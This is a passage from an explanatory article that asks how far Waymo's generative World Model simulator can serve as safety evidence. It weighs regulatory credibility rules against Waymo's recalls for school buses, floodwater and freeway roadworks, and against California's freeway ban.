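The result also depends on the generated trucks being realistic in the ways that matter to the software. Suppose the model always draws them in good light, and this leaves out nine out of ten situations in which the real car would fail. The 3,000 clean runs then show only that p is below about one in 100. If the model leaves out every such situation, no number of runs will reveal the failures. The 3,000 variations on one street corner also provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent encounters would.

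As with the Veo simulator for robots, none of this matters much when engineers use the simulation only to look for faults, which they then confirm in a physical test.

### Credible for which claim?

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the claim it is used to support. A generated flood might show whether the driving software recognises water and decides to stop. It is much weaker evidence of whether the tyres would grip, because a video model learns what cars in water look like without measuring the forces on them.

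Guidelines from the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations call for an assessment of what a simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and software are sound, whether its users are qualified and whether it suits the purpose. The manufacturer should also compare the simulator's results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving that calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Since 2022 the European Union has required a credibility assessment from manufacturers who use simulation when seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle.

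American federal rules set no such standard. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate after a problem arises. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, NHTSA demanded a description of every relevant test and simulation, with the measures used, the findings and all related documents. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The letter doesn't describe how NHTSA would decide whether to believe a simulation.

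Waymo has published research on its safety methods for years, including tests of its software in simulated versions of real fatal crashes. Its announcement of the World Model contains videos and explanations but no validation figures, such as the error in the generated distances or how often the software behaves the same way in a real event and its generated copy. Google DeepMind's robotics researchers did publish a comparison of their Veo simulator with real trials. Waymo may have similar unpublished results.

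Such figures would be especially useful if Waymo both trains and tests its software with the World Model, because an error in the model that the software had learned to rely on during training would also be present in the test.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo issued six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates and chains | Software update |
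| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Restrictions at first; software in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering roadworks on freeways | Software update and better information about planned closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips for now; software in development |
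| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped at police hand signals | Software update |

Waymo's filings for the first four don't mention simulation as evidence or as part of the remedy. The oldest, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists 16 collisions and an update that "significantly reduced" their likelihood, but doesn't explain how Waymo measured the reduction.

The school bus case shows how a software update can undo good behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind a bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo deployed a correction in November 2025 after "successful validation", but the report doesn't describe the validation method.

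Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the correction. Austin ISD, the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the school year, five of them after Waymo had written to reassure the district. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation occurred after the correction, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*.

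School buses are common, so Waymo didn't need generated scenes of rare events to prepare for them. A large test set of recorded and altered bus stops, which every new version of the driving software had to pass, would have been more useful here. It isn't clear from the filing whether Waymo had one.

The flood recall is closer to the kind of problem the World Model is meant to address. On 20 April 2026, ten weeks after Waymo had shown its generated flood, an empty car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That was the wrong decision. Waymo's flood video shows that the model can generate a flood, but not whether the driving software would have stopped there. The video's cul-de-sac is also a poor substitute for a fast road, where the car has less time to decide.

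Waymo cited a different kind of simulation after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. NHTSA recorded that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. These figures support the claim that the car reacted quickly, but they don't settle whether it should already have been going more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby.

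NHTSA again asked for all relevant simulations. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the question but no answer, probably because the agency withheld it as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far the company's defence relied on simulation.

### Roadworks, and Waymo's reply

Waymo's critics point to mistakes that recur after the company has announced a fix. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars entered freeway roadworks in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of them on one day. Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

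California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless trips there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

Waymo replies that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt. Waymo also says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*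 (2026) reports that when Waymo expands to new places, it supplements simulation with closed-course trials and tests on public roads in stages.

The crash figures are a strong argument because they come from real roads. But they leave out cars that drive through roadworks without hitting anyone, so they don't establish that this danger is small. Eleven incidents in six weeks, after a recall for the same fault, don't seem isolated. The absence of school bus citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

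The department wants proof that the cars reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles, but it hasn't said what would count as proof. Generated closures could provide part of it, since Waymo can't practise on hundreds of real ones with workers present. To check whether the generated closures are realistic enough, Waymo could recreate the 11 autumn incidents and run the software that caused them. It should have recordings of the incidents, and it presumably still has that software. If the old software also drives between the cones in many generated versions, a clean result for its replacement would be some evidence that the problem is fixed. If the old software stops every time, the generated closures are missing whatever made it fail on the road.
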